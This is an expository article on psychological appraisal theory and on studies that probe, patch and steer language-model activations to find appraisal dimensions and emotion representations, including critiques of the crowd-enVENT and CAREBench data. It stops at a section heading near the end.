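# Appraisal dimensions encoded in language model activations

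## Appraisal theory and how a language model's activations are studied

Appraisal theory is a family of psychological theories according to which a person's emotions depend on how they judge their situation: whether it matters to their goals, who caused it, how sure they are of what is happening, and what they can do about it. Each such judgement is an appraisal, and each scale on which people make one, such as pleasantness or control, is an appraisal dimension. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can often name the emotion that a person in a short text probably feels, a task known as emotion inference. Researchers have begun to look for something like appraisals in the numbers a model computes while producing its answer.

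*Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) finds versions of appraisal theory in Aristotle, Spinoza and Hume, and credits its modern form to Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus in the 1960s. They wanted to explain why people respond to the same event with different emotions. Scherer and Moors (2019), in *The Emotion Process*, give an example in which more than 3,000 working adults in several countries imagined overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them at a party. About 43% expected to feel anger, 38% sadness, 24% contempt and 14% good humour, and many chose more than one. Appraisal theorists attribute this variation to how each person interpreted the remarks.

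### The dimensions

Moors and colleagues define appraisal as a process that detects and assesses what the environment means for someone's well-being. Theorists disagree about the full list of dimensions but mostly agree on a core set. Goal relevance is how much an event affects something the person cares about, and goal congruence is whether it helps or hinders. An exam result is equally relevant to students who pass and students who fail, but it is congruent only for those who pass. Agency concerns who or what caused the event: oneself, another person or circumstances. Certainty is how sure someone is about what is happening or will happen. Control, or coping potential, is how much they can change it. A woman who thinks her neighbour is keeping her awake has judged congruence and agency. If she does not know whether she can do anything about it, her appraisal also involves certainty and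 control.

Several of these words refer to more than one thing, which matters when measuring them. Only some theorists include pleasantness in their lists. Smith and Lazarus, in *Emotion and Adaptation*, deliberately leave it out because they consider it a property of the emotional response rather than a judgement that precedes it. If they are right, a measurement of pleasantness is partly a measurement of the emotion itself.

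Control and agency also overlap in people's ratings. *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) gives the example of a driver who forgets to set the brakes on a San Francisco hill, and who is responsible for the runaway car but has no control over it. But when students rated responsibility and control separately, their ratings formed a single dimension. Certainty split into two scales, one that included the question "How sure were you about what was happening in this situation?" and another, predictability, for how well the person could predict what would happen next. *Appraisal Theory* (Ellsworth, 2013) adds that a person can also be unsure what the right response is, or know it but doubt their ability to carry it out.

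Bernard Weiner approached the same subject by studying how people explain success and failure. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, sorts perceived causes by three properties. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person, stability is whether it lasts, and controllability is whether anyone could have chosen to change it. A low aptitude for mathematics is internal, stable and uncontrollable. Laziness is also internal and often seems stable, but people treat it as controllable. Reisenzein (2014), in *The Attributional Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, classifies Weiner's scheme as an appraisal theory.

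The scheme is useful here because each property has its own emotional consequences. Pride needs an internal cause. Weiner illustrates this with Kant's remark that everyone at a meal may enjoy the food, but only the cook can be proud of it. People feel guilt when they attribute a bad outcome to something they could have controlled, and anger when they attribute it to something someone else could have controlled. They feel pity when a victim could not control the cause of a misfortune, and hopelessness when a bad outcome has a stable cause. Weiner cites a survey by James Averill in which over 85% of the anger episodes people described involved either a voluntary, unjustified act or an avoidable accident. In a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, Weiner calls the links between causal properties and emotions definitively replicable.

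### Emotions as profiles

Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study was, by Ellsworth's account, the first major empirical study of appraisal theory. Participants recalled experiences of 15 emotions and rated each experience on a set of proposed dimensions. The ratings yielded six independent dimensions: pleasantness, anticipated effort, certainty, attention, self versus other responsibility and control, and situational control (whether people or impersonal circumstances were in charge). Almost every emotion had a distinct combination of ratings on these dimensions, although guilt closely resembled shame, and anger resembled contempt. Pleasantness explained most of the variation across all 15 emotions, but it did little to distinguish one unpleasant emotion from another, and agency accounted for most of those differences.

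The table combines their results with the proposals of Smith and Lazarus and of Weiner. The row for fear also draws on what Smith and Lazarus write about anxiety.

| Emotion | Effect on the person's goals | Agency | Control and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Harm | Oneself | One could have acted otherwise |
| Anger | Harm | Another person | The other could have acted otherwise |
| Sadness | Harm or loss | Circumstances | Little power to restore what is lost, little hope of improvement |
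| Fear | Possible harm | Circumstances, less strongly than for sadness | High uncertainty, doubtful ability to cope |
| Pride | Benefit | Oneself | Ability or effort will do, so control is not essential |

Ellsworth and Smith tested some of these profiles in reverse, starting with the appraisal and asking for the emotions. They had 240 Stanford undergraduates recall an unpleasant experience that fitted a given appraisal, for example one in which someone else was responsible, and then rate their emotions from 1 to 9. Guilt averaged 5.00 when the students saw themselves as responsible and 2.97 when they saw someone else as responsible. Anger was higher when they saw someone else as responsible, averaging 5.80 compared with 4.51.

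The remaining results were weaker. As predicted, students reported more sadness when circumstances beyond anyone's control had determined events (6.91 against 5.50). But they also described those events as more unpleasant, more important and more full of obstacles, and once the researchers adjusted for the other appraisals, the gap shrank to 6.19 against 5.52, too small to rule out chance. The researchers found no sign of the predicted link between uncertainty and fear. The human evidence linking agency to guilt and anger is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence linking circumstances to sadness or uncertainty to fear, and a language model that failed to reproduce the last two links would not clearly be wrong about people.

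Scherer and Moors warn that when participants imagine or recall events, they may answer from their beliefs about which appraisals go with which emotions. Language models learn from text written by people, which is full of these beliefs.

### The dog and the gate

Suppose a short text says that the narrator's dog ran into the road because the gate was open. In one version the narrator opened the gate, in another a neighbour did, and in a third the wind blew it open. Goal relevance and goal congruence are the same in all three versions, because the dog matters equally to the narrator and the event is equally unwelcome. Only agency changes, so the theory predicts that the narrator will feel guilt in the first version, anger in the second and sadness in the third.

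The emotion can also change when the agent stays the same but other dimensions vary. While the dog is still among the cars and the narrator cannot tell how things will end, the expected emotion is fear. If the dog dies, fear turns to sadness, as Smith and Lazarus describe for threats that become irreversible harm. If the narrator shuts the gate in time, the appraisal combines a good outcome with self-agency, which is the profile for pride.

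Controllability is harder to hold constant. In Smith and Lazarus's account, we blame someone for causing harm only if they could have acted otherwise. If the neighbour opened the gate to let firefighters through, the neighbour still caused the harm, but the narrator's anger should weaken or shift to another target. Replacing the neighbour with the wind changes agency and also removes any possibility of control. And a narrator who had been meaning to fix the latch for weeks might feel guilty even if the wind opened the gate. Writing texts that differ in exactly one appraisal is therefore difficult, and an experiment that claims to isolate one depends on how well its texts do this.

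### Whether appraisals cause emotions

Lazarus took the boldest position, writing with Smith that the evaluation causes the emotional response. They treat the connection as a law, so two people who appraise their situations alike will feel the same emotion, whatever the circumstances. On their account, separate appraisals first combine into a theme, which then produces the emotion, as blaming someone else produces anger. Klaus Scherer also gives appraisals a causal role, but in his account each appraisal acts directly on bodily responses, urges to act and expression, and the results feed back into further appraisal. He treats "anger" as a label that people may or may not give to the whole process.

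Other theorists have given up the causal claim. Moors, in *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, reports that Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony still use appraisals to describe which situations go with which emotions, and treat them as part of what a feeling contains. On that view, seeing somebody as blameworthy is part of being angry and need not come before it. Moors finds this position puzzling, since some mental process has to get from the situation to the feeling. She also concedes that the causal claim is hard to test, because nobody can observe an appraisal directly. Ellsworth doubts that there is a single answer to whether appraisals cause emotions or are part of them. She points out that water can cause a seed to become a plant and is also part of the plant. Emotions can also alter later appraisals.

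Experiments on language models raise this dispute in a changed form. If a model's activations contain a judgement that the neighbour caused the escape, and the model then answers "anger", the judgement may have led to the answer. The model may also have identified anger first, which then led to the judgement, or both may come separately from the wording of the text. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* that appraisals in the models they studied may only correlate with emotions, or that the emotions may influence the appraisals.

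### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Tak and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers.

Each layer makes two additions to a token's list. An attention unit gathers information from that token and the tokens before it. A feed-forward unit then does further processing at that one position, without looking at the others. The layer adds both outputs to what it received:

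hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the token's hidden state after layer l, aₗ is the output of attention, and mₗ is the output of the feed-forward unit. The hidden state is a running total that each layer adds to. An "activation" is any of these lists of numbers at one token and one layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every possible next token. To study emotion inference, Tak and colleagues wrote prompts in which the next token should be an emotion word, and compared the scores of the emotion words on their list. Much of the research therefore concentrates on the final token. In the gate story, the word "neighbour" appears in the middle, so attention has to carry information about it to the last position before it can affect the answer.

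Most of the methods also assume the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations along which the concept varies. A direction associated with one emotion concept, such as fear, is called an emotion vector. Tak and colleagues adopt the hypothesis but note that it still needs clearer and stronger foundations.

### What probing, patching and steering can show

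Probing tests whether a model's activations contain particular information. The researcher runs many texts through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and trains a linear probe, a weighted sum of those activations, to predict a label or a human rating, such as the narrator's degree of control. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts. If it predicts well, the label or rating can be recovered from that layer with a linear readout. This does not show that the model uses the information, and the probe may have learned to detect something else that tends to occur with it. For example, a probe for other-agency might be responding to any mention of a neighbour.

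Activation patching tests whether a component carries information that affects the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on the neighbour version of the story and saves the activations at one place. The researcher then runs it on the narrator version, replaces the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as normal. If the answer switches from guilt to anger, the saved activations carried enough information to switch it. That information may include much more than agency, such as an emotion the model had already computed. Tak and colleagues point out that a switch is unsurprising in the last layers, because by then the hidden state has accumulated nearly everything the answer depends on.

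Steering tests whether changing a model's activations in a particular way changes its output. The researcher takes a direction, often one obtained from a probe, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running. If the direction represents self-agency, adding it to the activations for the wind version should move the answer from sadness towards guilt. This would be stronger evidence than a successful probe because it would show that changing the activations affects the output. It would not show whether the model relies on that direction without intervention. If the self-agency direction overlaps with the one for guilt, the researcher may also have steered the model directly towards guilt without noticing.

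### Inferring an emotion and being in one

A reader of the gate story can conclude that the narrator feels guilty without feeling guilty themselves, and may instead feel pity or nothing. Moors allows that perceiving another person's emotion and experiencing one's own may involve similar processes, but the contents differ. People can become aware of their own appraisals, urges and bodily responses, but they have no such access to anyone else's.

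Smith and Lazarus draw a related distinction between knowledge and appraisal. They would call it "cold" knowledge to work out that the neighbour caused the dog's escape, because the conclusion has no consequences for the person who reaches it. Blaming the neighbour for a harm to oneself is a "hot" appraisal. Inferring someone else's emotion seems to require only cold knowledge. A system could track who opened the gate, and how the narrator must see it, without having any stake in what happens to the dog.

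The human studies described above mostly asked people about their own experiences, whereas Tak and colleagues asked models about the writers of short texts. A probe that recovers other-agency from the neighbour version has found a representation of the narrator's position. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) makes a corresponding distinction for language models between representing an emotion concept and being in the state it refers to. An own-situation representation, meaning an activation pattern that tracked how things stood for the model in its own current task, would be a different finding. Testing for one requires experiments in which the model has a task that can go well or badly.

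## Human appraisal ratings and how well models reproduce them

Training a probe for an appraisal requires texts with appraisal ratings. In early collections, readers provided these ratings. For *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020), annotators judged the appraisals behind 1,001 short event descriptions without access to the private state of the people who had experienced the events. A follow-up, *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021), concluded that those people should ideally provide the ratings themselves.

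Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, collected ratings in this way for crowd-enVENT, the corpus that Tak and colleagues later used for their probes. In 2021 they paid 2,379 native English speakers to recall an event that made them feel a particular emotion and complete a sentence such as "I felt anger when/because...". The texts average about 20 words. Each writer then rated how far 21 statements applied to the event, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The corpus has 6,600 texts: 550 for each of ten emotions, 550 about events that caused no particular emotion, and 275 each for guilt and shame, which people find hard to tell apart.

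In a second phase, five new people read each of 1,200 texts with the emotion words blanked out. They guessed the writer's emotion and then tried to reproduce the writer's ratings. The 60 readers who came closest earned a £5 bonus.

Tak and colleagues say the corpus has 6,800 texts and 23 appraisal variables, but their appendix lists only 21 variables, and its counts per emotion add up to 6,000 texts. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) reports the original figures of 6,600 texts and 21 variables, so the larger numbers are probably mistakes.

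### How closely readers match writers

A single reader reconstructs a particular writer's appraisals only loosely. On a 1-to-5 scale, Troiano and colleagues found a root mean square error of 1.57 points between a writer and a reader, and 1.48 between two readers of the same text. For comparison, two people who each picked a rating at random would have an error of 2.0, and someone who always answered 3 would have an error of 1.41 against ratings spread evenly over the scale.

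Readers' ratings match writers' much better when averaged, with the two averages within one point of each other for every emotion and every statement. Troiano and colleagues conclude that readers' annotations are reliable. That seems right for what an emotion such as pride or fear is usually like, but less so for one person's experience of it.

Readers judged some texts more accurately than others. The writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" felt pride, and the readers' appraisals differed from the writer's by only 0.65. Another writer felt fear on going into hospital. All five readers identified the fear, but their appraisals were off by 2.08, probably because they could not tell from the text whether this was an emergency, a planned operation or a visit. A third writer was proud of putting together an aunt's funeral service, but all five readers answered "sadness".

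Troiano and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, an earlier language model, on 4,860 of the writers' texts to predict the ratings. For each of nine statements, the table gives the wording, the error of the five readers' majority answer, and RoBERTa's error.

| Dimension | Statement | Readers' error | RoBERTa's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | The event was pleasant. | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Goal relevance | I expected the event to have important consequences for me. | 1.52 | 1.57 |
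| Goal support | I expected positive consequences for me. | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Own responsibility | The event was caused by my own behavior. | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| Others' responsibility | The event was caused by somebody else's behavior. | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Situational responsibility | The event was caused by chance, special circumstances, or natural forces. | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| Own control | I was able to influence what was going on during the event. | 1.48 | 1.35 |
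| Predictability | I could have predicted the occurrence of the event. | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| Anticipated consequences | I anticipated the consequences of the event. | 1.61 | 1.50 |

Across all 21 statements, RoBERTa's error was 1.40 and the readers' was 1.46. Troiano and colleagues concede that the comparison is not quite fair, since RoBERTa had learned from thousands of writers' own ratings while the readers had to guess them.

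None of the statements measures certainty about what was happening. Troiano and colleagues included such a statement in a pre-test but dropped it because the answers hardly varied. They suspect that people who can describe an event usually feel they understood it. The nearest substitutes are predictability and anticipated consequences, so a "certainty" probe trained on this corpus would measure something different from the certainty in Smith and Ellsworth's study.

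### What a probe is trained to predict

Tak and colleagues trained their probes on the writers' ratings. These ratings record what a writer remembered thinking about an event, sometimes long afterwards, rather than a reader's judgement or an appraisal by the model.

The writers knew which emotion they were supposed to describe before they rated anything, so some of their ratings may reflect beliefs about what anger or guilt involves, as Scherer and Moors warned. Where a text leaves out what the writer thought, a probe can only predict it from what people usually think in such cases. Those predictions can be good, as RoBERTa's were, if the probe learns the typical ratings for each kind of event. So even if a model matches the writers' ratings better than readers do, that doesn't show it inferred what those particular writers thought.

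### Ratings that rise and fall together

Troiano and colleagues publish the writers' average rating of each statement for each emotion. A selection of these averages shows how the ratings separate emotions and where two ratings carry nearly the same information.

| Emotion | Pleasantness | Goal support | Own responsibility | Own control | Others' responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
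| Pride | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Guilt | 1.6 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Anger | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Sadness | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Fear | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Responsibility ratings separate guilt from anger, as the theory predicts. Sadness and fear have nearly the same ratings in these columns. Fear should score lower than sadness on anticipated consequences, but it averages 2.7, only slightly below sadness at 2.9.

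Average ratings of pleasantness and goal support have a correlation of 0.99 across all 13 categories, including "no emotion". Own responsibility and own control correlate at about 0.9, which is similar to Ellsworth and Smith's finding that students' ratings of responsibility and control formed a single dimension. Goal relevance is more independent, with a correlation of only about 0.3 with pleasantness. Correlations between individual ratings are likely to be lower, because averaging removes the differences between people who felt the same emotion.

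A probe trained on such data to detect goal support can score well by detecting pleasantness, because the two rarely differ. The direction it finds will then resemble the direction for pleasantness, and steering along one will also move the model along the other. Separating goal support from pleasantness requires texts in which they conflict, such as one about a painful dental operation that ends months of toothache. Own responsibility and own control also need texts that separate them, and the driver with the runaway car in San Francisco would be a suitable case.

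### Can the emotion be named without the appraisals?

Troiano and colleagues also tested how well the appraisals predict the emotion. They scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. A classifier given only the writer's 21 ratings scored 0.35 at picking the right category out of 13, compared with 0.08 for random guessing. A classifier given only the text scored 0.59, and adding the ratings raised this to 0.61. The gain was larger for guilt, where F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

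A system can therefore name most emotions about as well from the text alone, so a correct emotion label is weak evidence that a language model has used anything like an appraisal. For this reason, researchers also ask models about the appraisals directly.

Ala Tak and Jonathan Gratch's *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?* (2023) was an early test of how well models reproduce human appraisal ratings. Their 2024 paper found that GPT-4's judgements were closer to those of third-person observers than to people's accounts of themselves. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* then had GPT-4 rate texts from crowd-enVENT, and found it about as good as human readers. Both results are to be expected, because a model, like a reader, has only the text to go on, even when a prompt tells it to imagine being the writer.

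### CAREBench

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) is a test that follows the steps from event to emotion. A thousand people in Britain and the United States described a recent emotional event in about 95 words, with a chatbot arranging their answers into a story. They then explained in their own words how much the event mattered, whether things went as expected, how it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control, and who or what was responsible. After that they rated 22 statements, such as "This situation is under my control", from 1 to 5, and chose any number of labels from ten groups of positive emotions and ten of negative ones.

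For 500 of the stories, five observers each went through the same steps, seeing only the story. Their ratings broadly resembled the narrators', but the observers tended to rate events as more urgent and to choose fewer emotions. For example, one narrator reported that the death of a friend's 96-year-old mother "didn't really help or hurt me", while an observer answering in the narrator's place wrote that it hurt.

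Sun and colleagues gave the same tasks to six models and treated the narrators' answers as correct. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, two smaller general-purpose models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B), and two models with specialised training (PsyLLM on counselling dialogues and EmoLlama on emotion analysis). Three of the models came closer to the narrators' ratings than the human observers did.

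The models were most accurate on whether the situation mattered to the narrator and least accurate on accountability, control and certainty. Sun and colleagues compare this to the order in which children learn to understand these appraisals. At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that nearly all the narrators gave a high rating to "This situation matters to me", so a model could do well by always agreeing with that statement. The human observers also made larger errors on most statements about accountability, control and certainty, which suggests that the stories often don't give enough information to judge them.

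The models could use good information about appraisals when they had it. Every model's ratings improved when Sun and colleagues added the narrator's own explanations to the story, but most models' ratings got worse with explanations the model had written itself. GPT-5.2's score for negative emotions also fell by 0.10. The models tended to exaggerate the emotion in their explanations, and Sun and colleagues suspect that this distorted the later answers.

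### Swapping the reasoning

The most informative experiment tests whether a model's answers change when the appraisal changes. For each of the 22 statements, Sun and colleagues selected stories on which the narrator and an observer had given ratings on opposite sides of the midpoint. One might have felt in control, for example, while the other thought the narrator was not. The model answered once with the story and the narrator's explanation, and once with the same story and the observer's explanation. The researchers then compared two changes:

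model's change = f(s, r_observer) − f(s, r_narrator)

human difference = a_observer − a_narrator

Here s is the story, r is an explanation, a is the human rating, and f(s, r) is the model's rating. If the model accounts for the appraisal, the two changes should correlate across stories. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison for emotion strength and emotion labels.

In the table, lower appraisal error is better. The emotion scores are F1, averaged over stories. The last column describes how well the models' appraisal ratings followed the swap.

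| | Appraisal error | Negative emotions | Positive emotions | Ratings follow the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.389 | 0.564 | 0.615 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.639 | 0.490 | Moderately to strongly |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.630 | 0.556 | Moderately to strongly |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.430 | 0.617 | 0.513 | Moderately to strongly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.395 | 0.601 | 0.450 | More weakly |
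| PsyLLM | 0.349 | 0.593 | 0.441 | More weakly |
| EmoLlama | 0.443 | 0.532 | 0.224 | Hardly at all |

Llama and Qwen were almost equally good at naming negative emotions, and both beat the human observers. But Llama's appraisal ratings and choice of negative emotions followed the swapped explanations less closely than Qwen's did. PsyLLM, which had the lowest appraisal error, also responded weakly to the swapped explanations. Sun and colleagues conclude that good emotion prediction does not imply sensitivity to appraisals, and that some models may rely on associations instead. Llama probably did not ignore the explanations, because its ratings improved more than any other model's when it received the narrator's explanations.

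A strong response is harder to interpret. An explanation such as "I had no control" nearly states the rating, so a model may only need to read the explanation correctly. Two people's explanations of a story can also differ in several appraisals at once, and in how emotional they sound. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not prove that the models reason causally from appraisals to emotions.

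The emotion scores have their own weakness because some stories state how the narrator felt. One of the questions that prompted each story asked how the situation had left the narrator feeling, and one narrator, whose basketball team had lost, reports feeling "upset and frustrated after the game". In such cases a model can find at least part of the emotion label in the text without inferring anything about goals or control.

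Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the ten models whose activations Tak and colleagues examined. Its results here are a reason not to assume that a model that names the right emotion used an appraisal to do so, even if a probe can find an appraisal in its activations.

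## Reading appraisals from activations, layer by layer

Tak and colleagues put each crowd-enVENT text into a prompt that opens with the question "What are the inferred emotions in the following contexts?" and gives two solved examples, the birth of a first child (joy) and the death of a dog (sadness). The new text comes next, followed by "Answer:". To look for appraisals, they measured the model's activations at the colon, the last token before the model's answer.

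When Llama 3.2 1B could answer with any word, it rarely produced the writer's label. Tak and colleagues therefore compared each model's scores for only 13 labels (twelve emotions and "neutral") and took the highest-scoring label as its answer. Every model then matched the writer's label on roughly 40% or more of the texts. Random guessing would match about 7%, and human readers match about 50%.

### A separate regression for each appraisal and layer

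In Llama 3.2 1B, the hidden state at one token and one layer is a list of 2,048 numbers. Call this list x. The probe is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

r̂ₐ = vₐ · x + bₐ

Here a is an appraisal such as pleasantness, vₐ is the list of weights, bₐ is the constant, and r̂ₐ is the predicted rating. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to bring the predictions as close as possible to the writers' ratings. The writer of "A housemate came at me with a knife" felt fear and gave ratings of 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency, which are the targets for that text. The trained weights vₐ also serve as the direction for appraisal a.

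Tak and colleagues fitted a new regression for every appraisal at every layer, so the probe at layer 10 inherits nothing from the one at layer 5. They also compared different places within a layer, such as the feed-forward output and the hidden state. They then scored each probe on texts that it had not seen in training, using R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σ(r − r̄)²

In this formula, r is a writer's actual rating and r̄ is the average rating. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that does no better than predicting the average rating every time has an R² of 0. Tak and colleagues plot the scores but don't quote them in the text, so their argument depends on how the scores change with depth. The scores are low in the early layers, rise towards the middle, and don't improve significantly after layer 10 for any appraisal.

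One benchmark for a probe's score is how well someone could predict the ratings from the writer's emotion alone, by always guessing that emotion's average rating. The averages that Troiano and colleagues published allow a rough calculation for joy, pride, guilt, anger, sadness and fear. This strategy would reach an R² of at least 0.65 for pleasantness, because the averages are so far apart (4.7 for joy, 1.2 for anger). It would reach only about 0.1 for others' responsibility, assuming that individual ratings vary around the averages by about as much as RoBERTa's prediction error. A pleasantness probe with an R² of 0.6 could therefore be detecting only the emotion, while an other-agency probe with an R² of 0.3 would be detecting information beyond it. Tak and colleagues do not make this comparison.

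### Ten models for emotions, one for appraisals

Tak and colleagues ran their emotion probes and patching experiments on ten models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. They report appraisal probes only for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the ten, which they chose for the detailed work to save computing time. Their claim that the findings hold across model families and sizes refers to the findings about where a model determines an emotion. The experiments don't test whether a 14-billion-parameter model encodes appraisals in the same way.

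They also analysed only the texts on which the model's answer matched the writer's label. That left at least 2,700 texts per model, but for the least accurate model it meant discarding more than half the corpus. This filter is sensible for studying emotions, because if a model answers "anger" to a text about guilt, its activations are poor evidence of how models recognise guilt.

The filter is more of a problem for appraisals. It probably favours texts where the situation clearly suggests one emotion, and removes those where the writer judged the situation unusually. Human readers answered "sadness" for the writer who was proud of arranging an aunt's funeral. If a model did the same, that text would drop out of its sample. But the appraisal matters most in texts like this, because the event alone suggests the wrong emotion.

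The filter also ties appraisals more closely to emotions. It keeps only texts for which the model is about to give the writer's own label, so the activations at the last token must at some point contain enough information to identify that label. A probe can then predict pleasantness by detecting that the model is about to answer "joy". Without the filter, the model would mislabel some texts, and a probe that relied on its answer would make errors on them. Scores for appraisals that closely follow the emotion are therefore likely to be higher than they would be on the whole corpus.

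There are also two smaller effects. Each model has its own set of surviving texts, so a difference between two models may partly reflect a difference between their samples. Emotions that a model seldom names correctly also end up with few examples, which Tak and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

A researcher could test how much the appraisal probes depend on the model's answer by training them on texts that the model labels correctly and then applying them to texts that it labels incorrectly. If the model answers "sadness" to the funeral story but the probe still predicts a high rating for the writer's own responsibility, the probe must be using information other than the answer.

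### Where the model settles on an emotion

Tak and colleagues trained a second kind of probe to locate the emotion itself. It works like the appraisal probe but scores each emotion and predicts the one with the highest score. In Llama 3.2 1B, its accuracy on new texts rises until layer 10 of 16 and then stays about level. The other nine models show a similar pattern. Layer 10 is nearly two thirds of the way through the model, so "middle layers" in this study often means layers somewhat past the middle.

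A plateau shows at which layer the label becomes readable, but not which parts of the model produce it. To find those parts, Tak and colleagues used activation patching. They paired texts with different labels, such as a source text that the model labels "guilt" and a target text that it labels "anger". They copied activations at the last token from the source run into the target run, and counted a success only if the model's answer changed to the source's exact label, so a change from anger to an emotion close to guilt counted as a failure.

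They also ran knockouts, which remove information instead of transferring it. In one version they set the activations at a given point in the model to zero. In the other they replaced them with random numbers of the same overall size, because a list of zeros might disrupt the model just by being unlike anything it normally computes. If accuracy falls after a knockout, the model's answers depended on the activations that were removed.

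The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B.

| | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion probe | Accuracy rises unevenly with depth | Accuracy rises steadily, then levels off near layer 10 | Same as feed-forward |
| Patching | Transfers the emotion only around layers 9 to 11 | Transfers it in slightly later layers | No effect in early layers, high success from about layer 10 |
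| Knockout | Largest loss around layers 9 to 11, with a sharp drop at layer 10 | Largest loss around layers 9 to 11, but smaller than for attention at layer 10 | Large loss at every layer |

The most informative comparison is between the attention and hidden-state columns. Once the emotion is in the hidden state, copying the hidden state at any later layer will transfer the emotion. Attention output contains only what one layer adds, so if copying it works at layer 10 but not at layer 14, the relevant information arrives at the last token at layer 10. Tak and colleagues suggest that attention in a few consecutive layers collects emotional information from the rest of the text, and that the feed-forward units immediately after them process it.

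Other results fit this account. Removing attention from any one layer after layer 10, whether at the last token or at every token, barely affected the answer. Layer 9 is also the first layer where the last token attends strongly to the emotionally important words in the text. In earlier layers it attends mostly to syntax, and in the final few it attends mostly to itself.

The exact layer numbers are somewhat uncertain. In the comparison of ten models, Tak and colleagues patched five consecutive layers at once, because patching fewer had little effect on the larger models. In Llama 3.2 1B, a five-layer patch centred on layer 10 covers layers 8 to 12, nearly a third of the model. More exact figures come from narrower tests on that model, including three-layer patches on 200 pairs of texts and knockouts of single layers. These tests agree on layer 10, but they don't show that the other nine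 models have an equally narrow band.

All of these interventions concern the emotion label, and the information that attention brings in at layer 10 may not be an appraisal. It could be a single word such as "fault", or a prediction of the emotion formed at an earlier token. Tak and colleagues did not test source and target texts that share an emotion but differ in one appraisal.

### The first-word control

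Layers 9 to 11 might matter simply because the prompt asks a question and the model has to prepare an answer. To check this, Tak and colleagues kept the format of the prompt but asked the model for the first word of each text. For "My dog died last week", the correct answer was "My". For this task, patching worked best near the final layers, and the effective layers formed a less distinct group.

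This rules out the idea that layers 9 to 11 handle every question in this format, but it doesn't show that they specialise in emotion. In the first-word task the model has to copy a word, while in the emotion task it has to read a whole passage and choose a category. A closer control would ask for a different category, such as whether the event happened at work or at home. If layers 9 to 11 mattered there too, they would be where Llama 3.2 1B sums up a passage for many purposes, including identifying emotion.

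The researchers also tried four wordings of the emotion prompt and varied the number of solved examples. The probing and patching results stayed much the same, so the choice of layer 10 does not depend on one phrasing.

### What a weak early readout means

Tak and colleagues repeated the emotion probing with a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot. It did considerably better than the linear probe in the early layers, although it too peaked at around layer 10. The early layers evidently contain a good deal of information about the emotion in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

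However, a more powerful probe can compute part of the answer itself. If an early layer holds traces of the words "dog", "road" and "gate", a neural network probe might learn that this combination tends to go with fear, even if the model has not yet combined the words. The nonlinear result therefore shows that the necessary information is present early, but not whether the model has already used it. Tak and colleagues describe this comparison only for emotions, but the same caution applies to the low early scores for appraisals.

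Their account of the appraisal results is also not quite consistent. In the main text they write that a linear probe cannot find the appraisals in the early layers but that the signals are "strongly present" towards the final layers, which suggests that the signal keeps growing until the end. In the appendix they report that the model consolidates appraisals around the middle layers and that no appraisal's score increases significantly after layer 10. These descriptions can both be true if the scores plateau at layer 10, since the signal would still be strong in the final layers. The plateau is the safer reading because the appendix describes the actual measurements.

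It also means that appraisals and emotions become readable at about the same depth. If a model first judged who was responsible and then used that judgement to infer anger, one might expect a probe to recover responsibility a few layers before anger. The probes on Llama 3.2 1B show no clear gap. This is only weak evidence against the two-step account, because both steps could happen within layers 9 to 11. The judgement could also form earlier at another token, such as one in the middle of the gate story, before attention carries it to the end. The appraisal probes would miss this, because Tak and colleagues trained them only on the last token.

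### Do emotions form in the middle layers?

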